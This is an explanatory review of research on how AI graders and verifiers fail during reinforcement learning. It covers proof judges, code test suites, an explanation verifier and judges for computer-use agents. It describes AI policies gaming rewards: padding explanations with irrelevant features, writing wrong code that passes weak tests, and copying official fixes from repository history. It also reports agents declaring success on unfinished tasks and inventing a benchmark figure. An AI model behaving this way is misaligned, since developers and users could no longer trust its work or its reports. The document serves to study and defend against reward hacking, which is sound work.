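Language-model judges accepted the step. Wu and colleagues think the judges filled in the missing rule themselves because the conclusion seemed plausible. The researchers' own method rejected the step. It uses a language model to translate each step into formal logic, and then Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, tries to derive the conclusion from the cited premises alone.

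The judges' leniency did little harm here, since the rule was on the list and citing it would have repaired the step. Leniency is more dangerous when no such rule exists. A judge can also be too strict. In another step, one of two things had to be true, and each implied that there was no infection. The model correctly concluded that there was no infection, and Prover9 confirmed the step, but a judge rejected it, perhaps because it combined several inferences.

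The formal method agreed with human annotators, who were co-authors of the paper, on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of whole proofs. The best results for language-model judges were 87.2% and 83.9%, even though the judges had reference solutions and the formal method did not. The method's weak point is the translation, because Prover9 will accept the faulty step if the translating model adds rule 5 to the premises.

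### Weak proofs with high scores

Competition proofs are much harder to translate into formal logic than these puzzles, so Ma and colleagues studied graders that read ordinary mathematical prose. They collected 435 proofs of 145 competition problems, written by OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Experts scored each proof from 0 (incorrect) to 7 (fully correct), with 1 to 3 for partial progress and 4 to 6 for nearly complete proofs.

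The researchers then asked language models to grade the same proofs, with or without a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without this material, o3 overscored weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) by an average of 1.7 points. It also gave strong proofs about 0.8 points less than it did with the material. Together, these errors narrowed the gap between the scores of weak and strong proofs by about 2.5 points.

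How much o3 overscored was related to how well it could solve the problem itself. When it graded without the material, it overscored by an average of 1.4 points on problems where its own proofs scored 2 or less. This is consistent with Zhou's finding that a judge graded arithmetic answers far better when it first worked out its own.

Ma and colleagues also inspected the 20 proofs on which o3's grades with and without the material differed most, all by at least 4 points. Of these proofs, 80% looked sophisticated but contained a fundamental error. For one problem from the Putnam, a competition for university students, o3 with the material found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Without the material, it labeled the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7.

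A policy early in training will write many weak proofs, so grading errors on weak proofs matter most. A separate test used proofs by two small models, and about 70% of these proofs were worth 0. Without the material, the average error was 1.8 points for o3 and 3.7 for DeepSeek-R1. With it, the errors fell to 0.5 and 0.8.

The best grader in the study, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with the material and takes the median score. On the main set of proofs, its average error was 0.93 points, compared with 1.68 for a single run without the material. ProofGrader still overscored 10.8% of the proofs by more than one point and underscored 12.2%. In one overscored proof, DeepSeek-R1 had claimed that an expression is never negative. The claim is false and the whole argument depends on it, but ProofGrader treated it as merely needing more justification.

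ProofGrader also works only on problems that someone has already solved. Its accuracy depends on using the same marking scheme as the human experts. When the researchers generated a new scheme with the same model and prompt, the average error of a single run rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points.

### Convincing proofs of false statements

Gonzalez and colleagues studied proofs in university mathematics rather than school competitions. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts scored them as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof passes if it scores at least 0.9, which allows a small oversight but not a logical error. The researchers then gave the proofs and a marking scheme for each problem to seven language-model judges. Of the proofs the experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

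A few of the problems turned out to ask for a proof of a false statement. These make a good test because any such proof must contain an error, however reasonable it looks. For a false statement in algebra, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 gave a proof that relied on the invented fact that K[x, y], the set of polynomials in x and y, is a principal ideal domain. This would mean that any set of these polynomials closed under addition, and under multiplication by any polynomial in K[x, y], consists of the multiples of a single polynomial.

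The polynomials in x and y with no constant term are a counterexample. If they were all multiples of a single polynomial in the set, that polynomial would have to divide both x and y. Only nonzero constants do, and the set contains none. The experts gave the proof 0. Yet nearly all the judges gave 0.9 to solutions that relied on invented facts like this one, and GPT-5.2 Pro called one such argument "mathematically sound and well-structured".

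Solutions showing that a statement was false did not always get full marks. In another problem, one half of an "if and only if" claim was false, and some models correctly gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 scored one of these answers 0.75 because the answer didn't prove the claim as stated. If a judge scores invented proofs at 0.9 and correct refutations at 0.75, a policy gets more reward for inventing a proof.

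Even when a judge finds the error, it may not lower the score enough. In an analysis problem, GPT-5.2 Pro identified that a construction failed for a whole range of required cases, but still gave it 0.5. It also gave 0.5 to a response that contained only the problem and an error message, which isn't a near-miss but shows how readily this judge awarded partial credit.

The graded scale doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the judges were similarly lenient when asked only for a pass or a fail. Stricter instructions also made little difference. With a marking scheme that penalised using advanced theorems without proof, Llama 4 Maverick still passed 72.1% of the proofs the experts failed. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that better instructions won't solve the problem, but their comparison is imperfect because the experts never graded with the stricter scheme.

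### One small change in a formal proof

Ulusan and colleagues tested whether models can detect errors in formal proofs, which are written in a programming language so that software can check them. Each of their 250 test pairs contains a correct proof in Lean, a widely used proof checker, and an incorrect attempt at the same theorem. In 50 of the pairs, the two proofs differ by one minimal change, such as the name of a variable or an assumption.

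A simple example shows what such a change can do. The theorem states that if a < b and b < c, then a < c. Call the two assumptions h1 and h2. The correct proof applies a rule named lt_trans to h1 and then h2:

lt_trans h1 h2

This rule needs two inequalities that share a middle term, x < y and y < z. The incorrect proof swaps the assumptions:

lt_trans h2 h1

Now the rule receives b < c followed by a < b. The first ends in c and the second begins with a, so they don't connect, and Lean reports an error. A person reading the proof would understand the idea and might not notice the swap.

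The researchers showed each pair to the models twice, in both orders, and counted a success only if the model chose the correct proof both times. A model that guessed at random would succeed 25% of the time. The table shows the results for three kinds of incorrect proof.

| Model | One minimal change | Long and elaborate | Python code instead of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 60% | 72% |
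| Selene-1-70B | 44% | 20% | 96% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28% | 2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 16% | 10% | 48% |

The best reported result for minimal changes was 46%. CompassJudger-14B, a model trained to compare answers, always preferred Lean to Python but almost never recognised a long, elaborate proof as wrong. This difference isn't visible in its 35% average over all five kinds of error, much as Robometer's failure to tell the drawers apart wasn't visible in its overall AUROC.

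DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was trained to write Lean proofs but was poor at comparing them. It picked the correct proof 95% of the time when that proof came first and 10% of the time when it came second, so it was mostly choosing by position. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that models trained only to produce correct proofs get little practice at finding errors.

### From grading to training

These four studies measured how graders scored existing proofs. None trained a policy against its graders, so the studies show which errors a policy could exploit but not whether it would learn to. Judges of school arithmetic accepted more wrong solutions as training went on, which is a reason to expect the same with proofs. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer graders may make fewer of these errors.

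The closest Ma and colleagues came to training was an experiment on selection. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and for each problem a grader picked the proof it scored highest. The proofs ProofGrader picked had an average expert score of 4.14, compared with 4.62 for the best proof for each problem. When the grader was o3 judging each proof only as correct or incorrect, the average was 2.48, partly because it couldn't rank the proofs it accepted.

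This is encouraging, but picking the best of 16 is mild optimisation. It can produce a KL divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, and training can go much further. The average score also doesn't show how many of the selected proofs were complete. Seven proofs worth 4 points each have the same average as four perfect proofs and three that score zero.

### What a proof checker leaves open

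A proof checker avoids these grading errors by verifying the result itself. In Lean, a theorem is a precise formal statement, and a proof is an object that has to match it. For example, the statement

n + m = m + n, for all natural numbers n and m

accepts only a proof that covers every pair of natural numbers. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and theorems it has already checked. A polished style makes no difference, and neither does a missing step that a reader could easily supply.

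Ulusan and colleagues call this kind of reward "perfectly accurate". It is accurate about whether the formal statement has been proved, but Lean can't check whether that statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove a property of every natural number greater than 0 and types "less than 0" by mistake. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement is true whatever the property is, and Lean will accept a very short proof. Definitions can cause the same problem. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different there.

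Who writes the formal statement therefore matters for training. If people write it and check it carefully, the policy has to prove what they intended. If the policy translates the problem itself and the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, the policy can earn the same reward by proving an easier statement. The training software must also reject unfinished proofs. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and gives a warning instead of an error, so software that looks only for errors would accept an unfinished proof.

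## Program checks that accept wrong answers

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every case that a theorem covers. Developers who train language models to write code usually rely on a weaker check, which runs the code on a few inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This check uses no learned reward model, but a wrong program can still earn the reward if its outputs are correct for those inputs.

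### A wrong function that passes every test

In an invented example, a policy has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. It writes this:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The tests check that the function returns 7 for [3, 7, 2], 10 for [10] and 4 for [4, 4, 1]. The function passes all three and earns the full reward. But it returns 0 for [−5, −2], which isn't in the list, because `best` starts at 0 and no negative number exceeds it. A test with only negative numbers would have exposed the error.

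Real test suites have similar gaps. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,861 tasks in which a coding agent has to fix a problem in an existing software project. They had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes and run them against each task's tests. In 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong fix earned the full reward. One task was to repair a function that inverts black-and-white images. The only test that counted called the function but didn't check the result, so a version that returned the image unchanged passed.

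Models also write wrong fixes that pass tests without being asked to. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked 873 coding attempts from the training data of an open model. All had passed their tests, but a language-model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong.

### Training with weaker and stronger tests

These audits don't show what happens to a policy that trains on such tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested this with a 1.5B Qwen model and 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a public collection. In one set of runs, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's original tests, about three on average. In the other set, about 100 automatically generated tests per problem replaced the originals. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the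 measures and decision rules before collecting the data.

The policies trained with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. Zhang counts a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. False positives made up 8.82% of all attempts, enough to account for the gap, and about 15% of the rewarded attempts. (One sentence in the paper calls the 8.82% a share of rewarded attempts, but the paper's other figures fit only a share of all attempts.)

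The additional reward came from false positives rather than better programming, but these did little measurable harm. On 292 held-out problems, the policies trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper confidence limit on this difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had chosen in advance. Both sets of policies outperformed the untrained model.

The false positives came mostly from a minority of problems. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model. For 77 of the 250 problems, at least one program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs for these 77 problems were false positives, compared with 2.1% for the rest.

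### How many of the programs were really wrong

A correct program can fail the extra tests, because those tests also contain mistakes. One problem asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. For "Aaa" the answer is 1, but the extra tests list 0 as the expected answer. The test makers generated the expected answers with a faulty reference solution, so 48 of the problem's 102 extra tests were wrong.

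Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 false positives under written rules, with a person deciding the disputed points for each problem. Of these, 1,342, or about 48%, were truly wrong programs, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. Truly wrong programs made up about 4% of all attempts. The other false positives either failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, unclear instructions or time limits, or remained unresolved. Under an early version of the rules, the share of truly wrong programs was 69%, but it fell as the audit found more defects in the tests. When Zhang repeated the experiment with small DeepSeek and Llama models, 45% and 63% of the false positives, respectively, were truly wrong.

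### Selection or learning

A policy can earn rewards for wrong programs without learning to exploit the tests. If it already writes certain wrong programs before training and the tests accept them, it will earn rewards for them from the start. Zhang calls this selection. If the policy instead learns to exploit the tests, false positives should become more common among its rewarded programs as training continues.

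False positives did not become noticeably more common as training went on. In the Qwen runs, they made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the DeepSeek runs, their share fell slightly.

Zhang also looked for the same mistakes in the untrained models, using 11 problem-and-model combinations that had persistent false positives and a typical wrong output. Zhang sampled new programs from the untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. In 9 of the 11 cases, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained policy's false positives. The policies also hadn't settled on one successful exploit. For the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs were different.

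Running the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps produced no growth either. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong evidence against growth, but the Llama runs would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

The way GRPO compares answers helps explain this. If a group of eight programs contains a correct one and a false positive, both earn 1, so the reward does not favor the wrong one. Training reinforces wrong code alone only when every rewarded program in a group is a false positive. This happened in 11.9% of the Qwen groups that contained a rewarded program, which makes the lack of growth more informative. The evidence is limited to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short problems.

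### When stronger tests improved the policy

Liu and colleagues found a larger benefit from better tests. They had a language model strengthen the test suites that had accepted wrong fixes, and kept a new suite only if the reference fix passed and the original faulty code failed. Checking the reference fix matters because new tests are often wrong. In Rajan's experiments, 65 of 105 tests written by a language model rejected the reference fix.

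Liu and colleagues then trained a 4B Qwen model on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. After 200 steps with the stronger tests, the model solved 59.1% of a separate set of software problems. With the original tests, its best result in the first 350 steps was 55.5%. The original tests also made the model look better during training. By step 250, all eight attempts in a group passed the original tests on 40.9% of the training tasks, compared with 29.0% under the stronger tests.

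This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang's result. Every task in this comparison had a test suite known to accept a wrong fix, while Zhang's audit found false positives for fewer than a third of the training problems. This comparison also used a larger model and longer tasks. Liu and colleagues don't identify which shortcuts the policy used, so they can't show whether it learned to exploit the tests or merely received less useful rewards. Most of their comparisons also use only one run per condition.

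### An exact verifier for explanations

In another experiment, the policy clearly changed its behaviour to suit a faulty program. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, the tool and the destination. These features had 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for software to compute the decision for each.

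The software can calculate which features mattered. A set of features is sufficient if no change to the other features could change the decision. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature from the set would make it insufficient. Suppose the only rule blocks interns from sending personal data. When an intern tries to send some, the minimal sufficient reason is the user's role and the type of data, and the choice of tool is irrelevant.

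The exact verifier finds the features that an explanation cites and calculates two quantities:

- Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason.
- Recall, R, is the largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers.

The score is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision. In a logged explanation from late in one run, the policy cited eight features, of which only three were relevant. It covered a complete reason, so R was 1, but P was 3/8. The score was therefore 0.75 / 1.375, or about 0.55.

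### Seven faulty versions and what they taught

Arunkumar and colleagues made seven degraded verifiers, each by changing one part of the exact verifier. They trained policies against each for 150 steps while the exact verifier also scored every answer. All policies started with a true score of 0.731 on access rules kept out of training. The table shows the final true scores, with two values where there were two runs. For random errors, it shows one of the three error rates tested.

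| Verifier | What it checks | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Precision and recall | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Recall, without a penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 |
| Random errors | Precision and recall, after misreading each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
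| Coarse groups | Precision and recall for groups of related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Precision and recall under rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Precision and recall for the features a judge finds | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier gave the explanation with eight cited features a perfect 1. Citing nearly every feature almost guarantees that the relevant ones are included, and this verifier doesn't penalise irrelevant ones. In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. At the end of the first run, the verifier gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.940, while their true score had fallen to 0.667. The recall-only verifier also led to padding. Word counts didn't reveal the padding because the explanations became slightly shorter.

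Checking only the decision failed for a different reason. The policy already stated the correct decision almost every time, so whole groups of answers earned the same reward, and the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The verifier checked the decision accurately, but the task was to explain the decision, which the verifier did not check.

Random errors did about as much damage as padding. Misreading each of ten features with a probability of 15% leaves 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, of explanations without an error, so the reward was much noisier than it would be if 15% of explanations contained an error. The number of cited features did not grow as it had under the sufficiency verifier.

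The exact score has its own weakness. It combines precision and recall into one number, F, so a developer who looks only at that number can miss padded explanations. When the researchers tested the models on five real access policies, the model that padded its explanations had high recall and low precision, yet it had the highest average score, 0.779, although the differences between models could be due to chance.

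### An audit before training

Arunkumar and colleagues audited the verifiers without a policy, whereas the robot reward check before training used the starting policy's own attempts. They wrote explanations that cited known sets of features. Some were complete, some covered half of a reason, some cited every feature, and others gave only a decision, gave the wrong decision or cited irrelevant features. A verifier's selection error is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error.

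For example, suppose four of the ten features form the only minimal reason. An explanation that cites two of them has P = 1 and R = 0.5, so it scores 0.67. One that cites all ten has P = 0.4 and R = 1, so it scores 0.57. The sufficiency verifier gives the second explanation a full score and the first a lower one, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The sufficiency verifier's selection error was 0.21, compared with about 0.50 for the decision-only verifier, which is no better than chance.

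The audit also records whether a verifier scores explanations too high or too low on average. A verifier that scores too high is called optimistic. The researchers then fitted a simple relation to their results:

loss in true score ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the answers in a group earned different rewards. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, for a calculated loss of 0.21 relative to training with the exact verifier. The measured loss was 0.204.

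That run was among those used to fit β, so the close match does not independently test the prediction. In ten more runs, mostly with different software settings or another model, the sufficiency verifier always reduced the true score compared with exact rewards, but only by 0.017 to 0.096. The average reduction in the original runs was 0.218, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The audit is therefore more useful for identifying risky verifiers than for estimating how much harm they will do.

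### Why padding spread and wrong programs did not

A learned verifier can't explain the difference, because programs computed both rewards. Longer training can't explain it either, because the padding exploit spread within 150 steps, while Zhang's false positives showed no growth over 400 or 800 steps.

A more likely explanation is that padding works for almost any request, so the policy can learn one habit and use it everywhere. The faulty `largest` function passes the tests for its own problem but would be useless for counting capital letters, so Zhang's policy would have needed to learn a separate wrong program for each weak suite. Similarly, Yue and Vance found that answers rewarded without any pattern didn't carry over to new questions, while a reward for length did.

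Padding an explanation also reduces the risk of a low score. A precise explanation can satisfy the sufficiency verifier too, but the policy has to identify the right features, which it can avoid by citing nearly all of them. For a programming problem, a correct program scores as high as a wrong one that passes the check, so the policy gains from the wrong program only when it can't readily write a correct one.

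Other experiments with programmed rewards fit this explanation. Egashira and colleagues made an arithmetic verifier accept any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the policy mostly added it to an ordinary calculation. Accuracy then only stalled below its usual level, because the policy could include the word and still do the arithmetic correctly.

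In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the policy could find the official fix in the software project's stored history. The share of attempts that searched the history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. This is another habit that works across many tasks, though it is not a near-miss, because a copied fix may be correct. No experiment has yet varied only how widely an exploit applies, and the studies differ in models, tasks and scoring.

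### Testing a verifier with generated wrong answers

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers. The method starts with a task whose answer is known and alters responses in ways that should make them wrong. It then runs each response through both the verifier and a stricter version, and records where the two disagree. If the ordinary verifier accepts a wrong response that the strict one rejects, the developer has found an error to fix.

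One of Ray's deliberately faulty verifiers accepted a response if the first number in it was correct. For 6 × 7, it would accept "42 looks right, but the final answer is 40". In one test, it accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to 0. A faulty code verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs, partly because it counted printed text as a result. Checking the function's return value instead reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to 0.

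These errors were easy to exploit. Ray ran a simple search that kept and altered whichever response templates earned the most reward. With the faulty mathematics verifier, the average reward reached 0.967, but only 15% of the responses were correct by the strict verifier's standard. Ray didn't train a language model this way, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly one would find the same errors.

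### What a zero error rate means

A zero in such a test means that the verifier rejected all the wrong answers the developer generated. Ray's wrong answers came from a list of known bug types, and the strict verifiers contained checks for those types, so Ray claims the zero only for the generated cases. Even with a random sample of 120 of a policy's wrong answers, zero acceptances would be consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2.5%.

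A verifier can also accept zero wrong answers by rejecting everything. The wrong answers for one test included 80 faulty instructions in JSON, a format for structured data. The widely used checker jsonschema accepted none of them, but only because it couldn't read any of them, so the result doesn't show whether it can recognise a wrong instruction. A fuzzing test should therefore include correct answers and report how many responses the verifier could read.

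How often a test suite accepts wrong answers also depends on who writes them, and a suite that rejects one model's attempts may still accept a stronger model's. Rajan asked two Claude models to write wrong fixes for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a common software repair benchmark. Sonnet 4 found one that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix in 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8%. Some of these fixes may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the task lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%.

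Damaging correct outputs can reveal grader errors that an agent looking for shortcuts misses. Rajan told an AI agent to look for shortcuts in a set of science tasks, and it earned no reward on any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then damaged correct outputs for 40 of the tasks, for example by scaling numbers or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, including four for tasks on which the agent had failed. One grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted tables in which the locations of those minimums were missing.

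Developers can find further errors during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large reinforcement learning run whose developers had audited the tasks beforehand but still merged 305 fixes into 114 collections of training tasks during the run. One public collection had revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another included problems with no instructions.

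## Computer tasks that look finished

A coding test can check a program's output directly, but an agent that operates a browser or a desktop leaves its result in places like a saved file, a changed setting or a row in a company's database. The grader often has only screenshots from the attempt, and an unfinished task can look finished in them.

### Why the final screen can mislead

An attempt can run to hundreds of steps, and the evidence that shows whether it succeeded may appear in a single early screenshot. A judge that is given only the last few screenshots misses it, and one that is given all of them at once may overlook it.

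An agent's own report of success is unreliable. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examined 125 tasks that an agent system had failed. In 111 of them, the system reported success although the final state was wrong. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes agents that take plausible steps and then declare success without checking the exported file or the saved settings.

Sometimes only the last step is missing. In *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), two attempts to rename a Chrome profile ended with the field still in edit mode, so the browser had not stored the change. The researchers then changed the software around the agent to reject the first "done" message, with an explanation, if the agent has made edits since its last save. The software always accepts the second "done", so a task with nothing to save can't get stuck.

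### Full marks at a login page

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a certain pair of shoes in a shopping cart. The agent finds the right shoes, but the shop requires a login and the agent has no password. It reports the problem and stops. The agent has made no mistake, but the shoes are not in the cart.

A single score can't express both facts. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, developed at Microsoft, therefore gives two. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

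process score = Σ points earned / Σ points available

The sums run over a list of criteria, called a rubric, and leave out any that do not apply. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise.

The rubric for the shoes might give 5 points for finding the right model, 2 for choosing the right size and 3 for adding them to the cart (these values are invented). The agent can't control the login page, so an agent that reports it clearly gets 10 out of 10 for process and 0 for outcome. An agent loses points for avoidable mistakes, such as giving up after one failed try.

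Now suppose the shop needs no login and the agent adds the wrong size. The user still has the wrong shoes, but the agent earns 8 out of 10, or 0.8, the score at which Rosset and colleagues count a process as successful. As with the progress scores for robots, a near-miss can earn a process score almost as high as a success does.

### How the Universal Verifier judges an attempt

A language model first writes the rubric from the task alone, without the agent's attempt. In early versions, a single request produced both the rubric and the scores, and the model tended to write criteria lenient enough for the agent to meet.

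Rubrics written this way can still include unnecessary requirements. For a task to find a live music event and then songs by its artists, an earlier rubric also required ticket information and web links, which the user hadn't requested. The current instructions forbid such additions. They also allow conditional criteria. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic, only the criterion that fits the shop's stock counts.

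The verifier scores each criterion separately, so the agent doesn't lose points several times for one mistake. In one task, the agent had to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier deducted points for that choice but not for the next step, looking up Timberlake's net worth. This scoring describes the agent's work fairly, but it gives partial credit for an answer about the wrong person.

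The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It can therefore check a criterion about the price against a page from early in the attempt and one about the cart against a later page. For an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the whole procedure took about 65 requests to a language model.

The verifier scores the agent's work against the rubric twice, first from the agent's written actions and then with the screenshots. Differences between the two scores can expose claims that the agent made up. In one case, the agent reported that a model had improved a captioning score by 6.2%, while the page it had visited gave 2.8%.

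A separate pass checks for side effects, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. One user asked for a comparison of shipping costs for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the cart. Side effects like this nearly always make the outcome a failure but reduce the process score only in proportion to their seriousness. An outcome can still pass with a trivial discrepancy, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not with an unrequested warranty.

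### Error rates on two sets of attempts

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two earlier judges. WebVoyager's judge, from 2024, receives up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge, from 2025, selects relevant screenshots and also uses the list of actions, but not the final answer, because the agent may have invented it.

All the attempts came from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a browser. Microsoft's annotators labeled the 140 attempts in the internal set. The Browserbase set has 106 attempts at other tasks, labeled by annotators managed by the company Browserbase. The table shows the error rates for outcomes.

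| Judge and model | False positives, internal | False negatives, internal | False positives, Browserbase | False negatives, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

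The Universal Verifier accepted the fewest failures on both sets. With a newer model, the other two judges accepted fewer failures but rejected many more successes, so the Universal Verifier's design accounts for part of its lead. For new tasks, the 8% from the other set is a better estimate than the 1% from the internal set, which is probably too optimistic because the researchers used that set to guide their design over 32 experiments.

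When most attempts fail, even a false positive rate of 8% can mean that many accepted attempts are failures. The published rates imply that the Browserbase set contains about 17 successes and 89 failures. The Universal Verifier accepted about 12 of the successes and 7 of the failures, so its precision, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, was only about 63%. The precision of WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o was about 22%. On the internal set, where more than half the attempts succeeded, nearly every attempt the Universal Verifier accepted was a real success.

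AgentRewardBench, an earlier project published in 2025 by Lù and colleagues, also found low precision. It collected 1,302 attempts at web tasks, labeled by experts, and none of the language-model judges it tested exceeded 70% precision, according to Rosset and colleagues. Some of the disagreement between judges and experts may come from errors in the labels. When an expert on the Microsoft project rechecked 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successes, 8 looked like failures. In one, the task asked for an item pictured in a desktop screenshot, and the agent had chosen one pictured in a mobile screenshot.

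### How well people agree

Accuracy says little when most attempts fail. On the Browserbase set, a judge that rejected everything would be right 84% of the time, not far below the Universal Verifier's 88%. Rosset and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 0 for a judge that rejects everything and 1 for perfect agreement. The Universal Verifier's κ for outcomes was 0.64 on the internal set and 0.58 on the Browserbase set, where κ between two human annotators was 0.53 to 0.57. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

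The conclusion is weaker when based on the judgments people made before seeing the verifier's reasoning. In a separate analysis, agreement between annotators and the verifier was 0.39 at that stage and rose to 0.63 after the annotators read the verifier's explanations. They changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure.

Some of the annotators' changes were clearly corrections. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters but picked a car that cost more than another one visible in the results. An annotator first trusted the careful search, then noticed the cheaper listing after reading the verifier's explanation. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the experiment can't distinguish those cases from corrections.

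### Comparing the database before and after

A grader that can read a website's database can check the result directly instead of inferring it from screenshots. For *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built six artificial websites that allow this, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. Their software records the database before and after each attempt and lists every row that differs. A language model then decides whether these are exactly the changes the task required.

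In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to move a meeting from Thursday to Friday. The agent creates a new meeting on Friday but leaves the old one in place. A screenshot of Friday looks right, but the database comparison shows one new row where there should be one changed row, which reveals that the agent duplicated the meeting instead of moving it. When a user only asks for information, the software compares the agent's reply with an answer computed in advance.

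A language model still has to interpret the changes, so this check can also make mistakes. Awadallah and colleagues say its labels are less noisy than the Universal Verifier's, and they use artificial websites whenever a task can be set on one.

Most websites don't let outsiders read their databases, so for live websites Fara-1.5 relies on the Universal Verifier and accepts attempts with a process score of at least 0.8. Many tasks also require a login or an irreversible action, such as a purchase, so they are unsuitable for practice on live sites. Web attempts make up 60.0% of its training samples, compared with 12.8% from the artificial sites.

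The attempt that was stopped at the login page could therefore become a training example. This is defensible, because Fara-1.5 learns by imitation and the agent's steps were correct. But the rule also admits avoidable failures. On one benchmark, the agent that generated the training attempts, built on GPT-5.4, passed on process in 79.6% of tasks and on outcome in only 57.4%, so at least 28% of the attempts that passed on process failed on outcome. Two more filters, for efficiency and for asking the user before irreversible steps, may remove some of these failures from the training data.

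### Probing the finished state

A verifier can inspect a desktop computer after the agent stops. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called VAGEN, which starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these don't show whether the task was completed, VAGEN checks earlier screenshots. If those aren't enough, it runs commands, opens files or clicks through the programs itself.

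Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 361 desktop tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and verifier. VAGEN's verdicts matched the human labels in 92.9% of attempts, compared with 84.7% for the best judge that only read the recorded attempt. Going by the published precision and recall, VAGEN accepted about 14 of 125 failures and the other judge about 30. When the benchmark's own test scripts supplied the labels, VAGEN scored 83.1% with its tools for inspecting the computer. Without them it scored 78.5%, only slightly better than the other judge's 78.1%.

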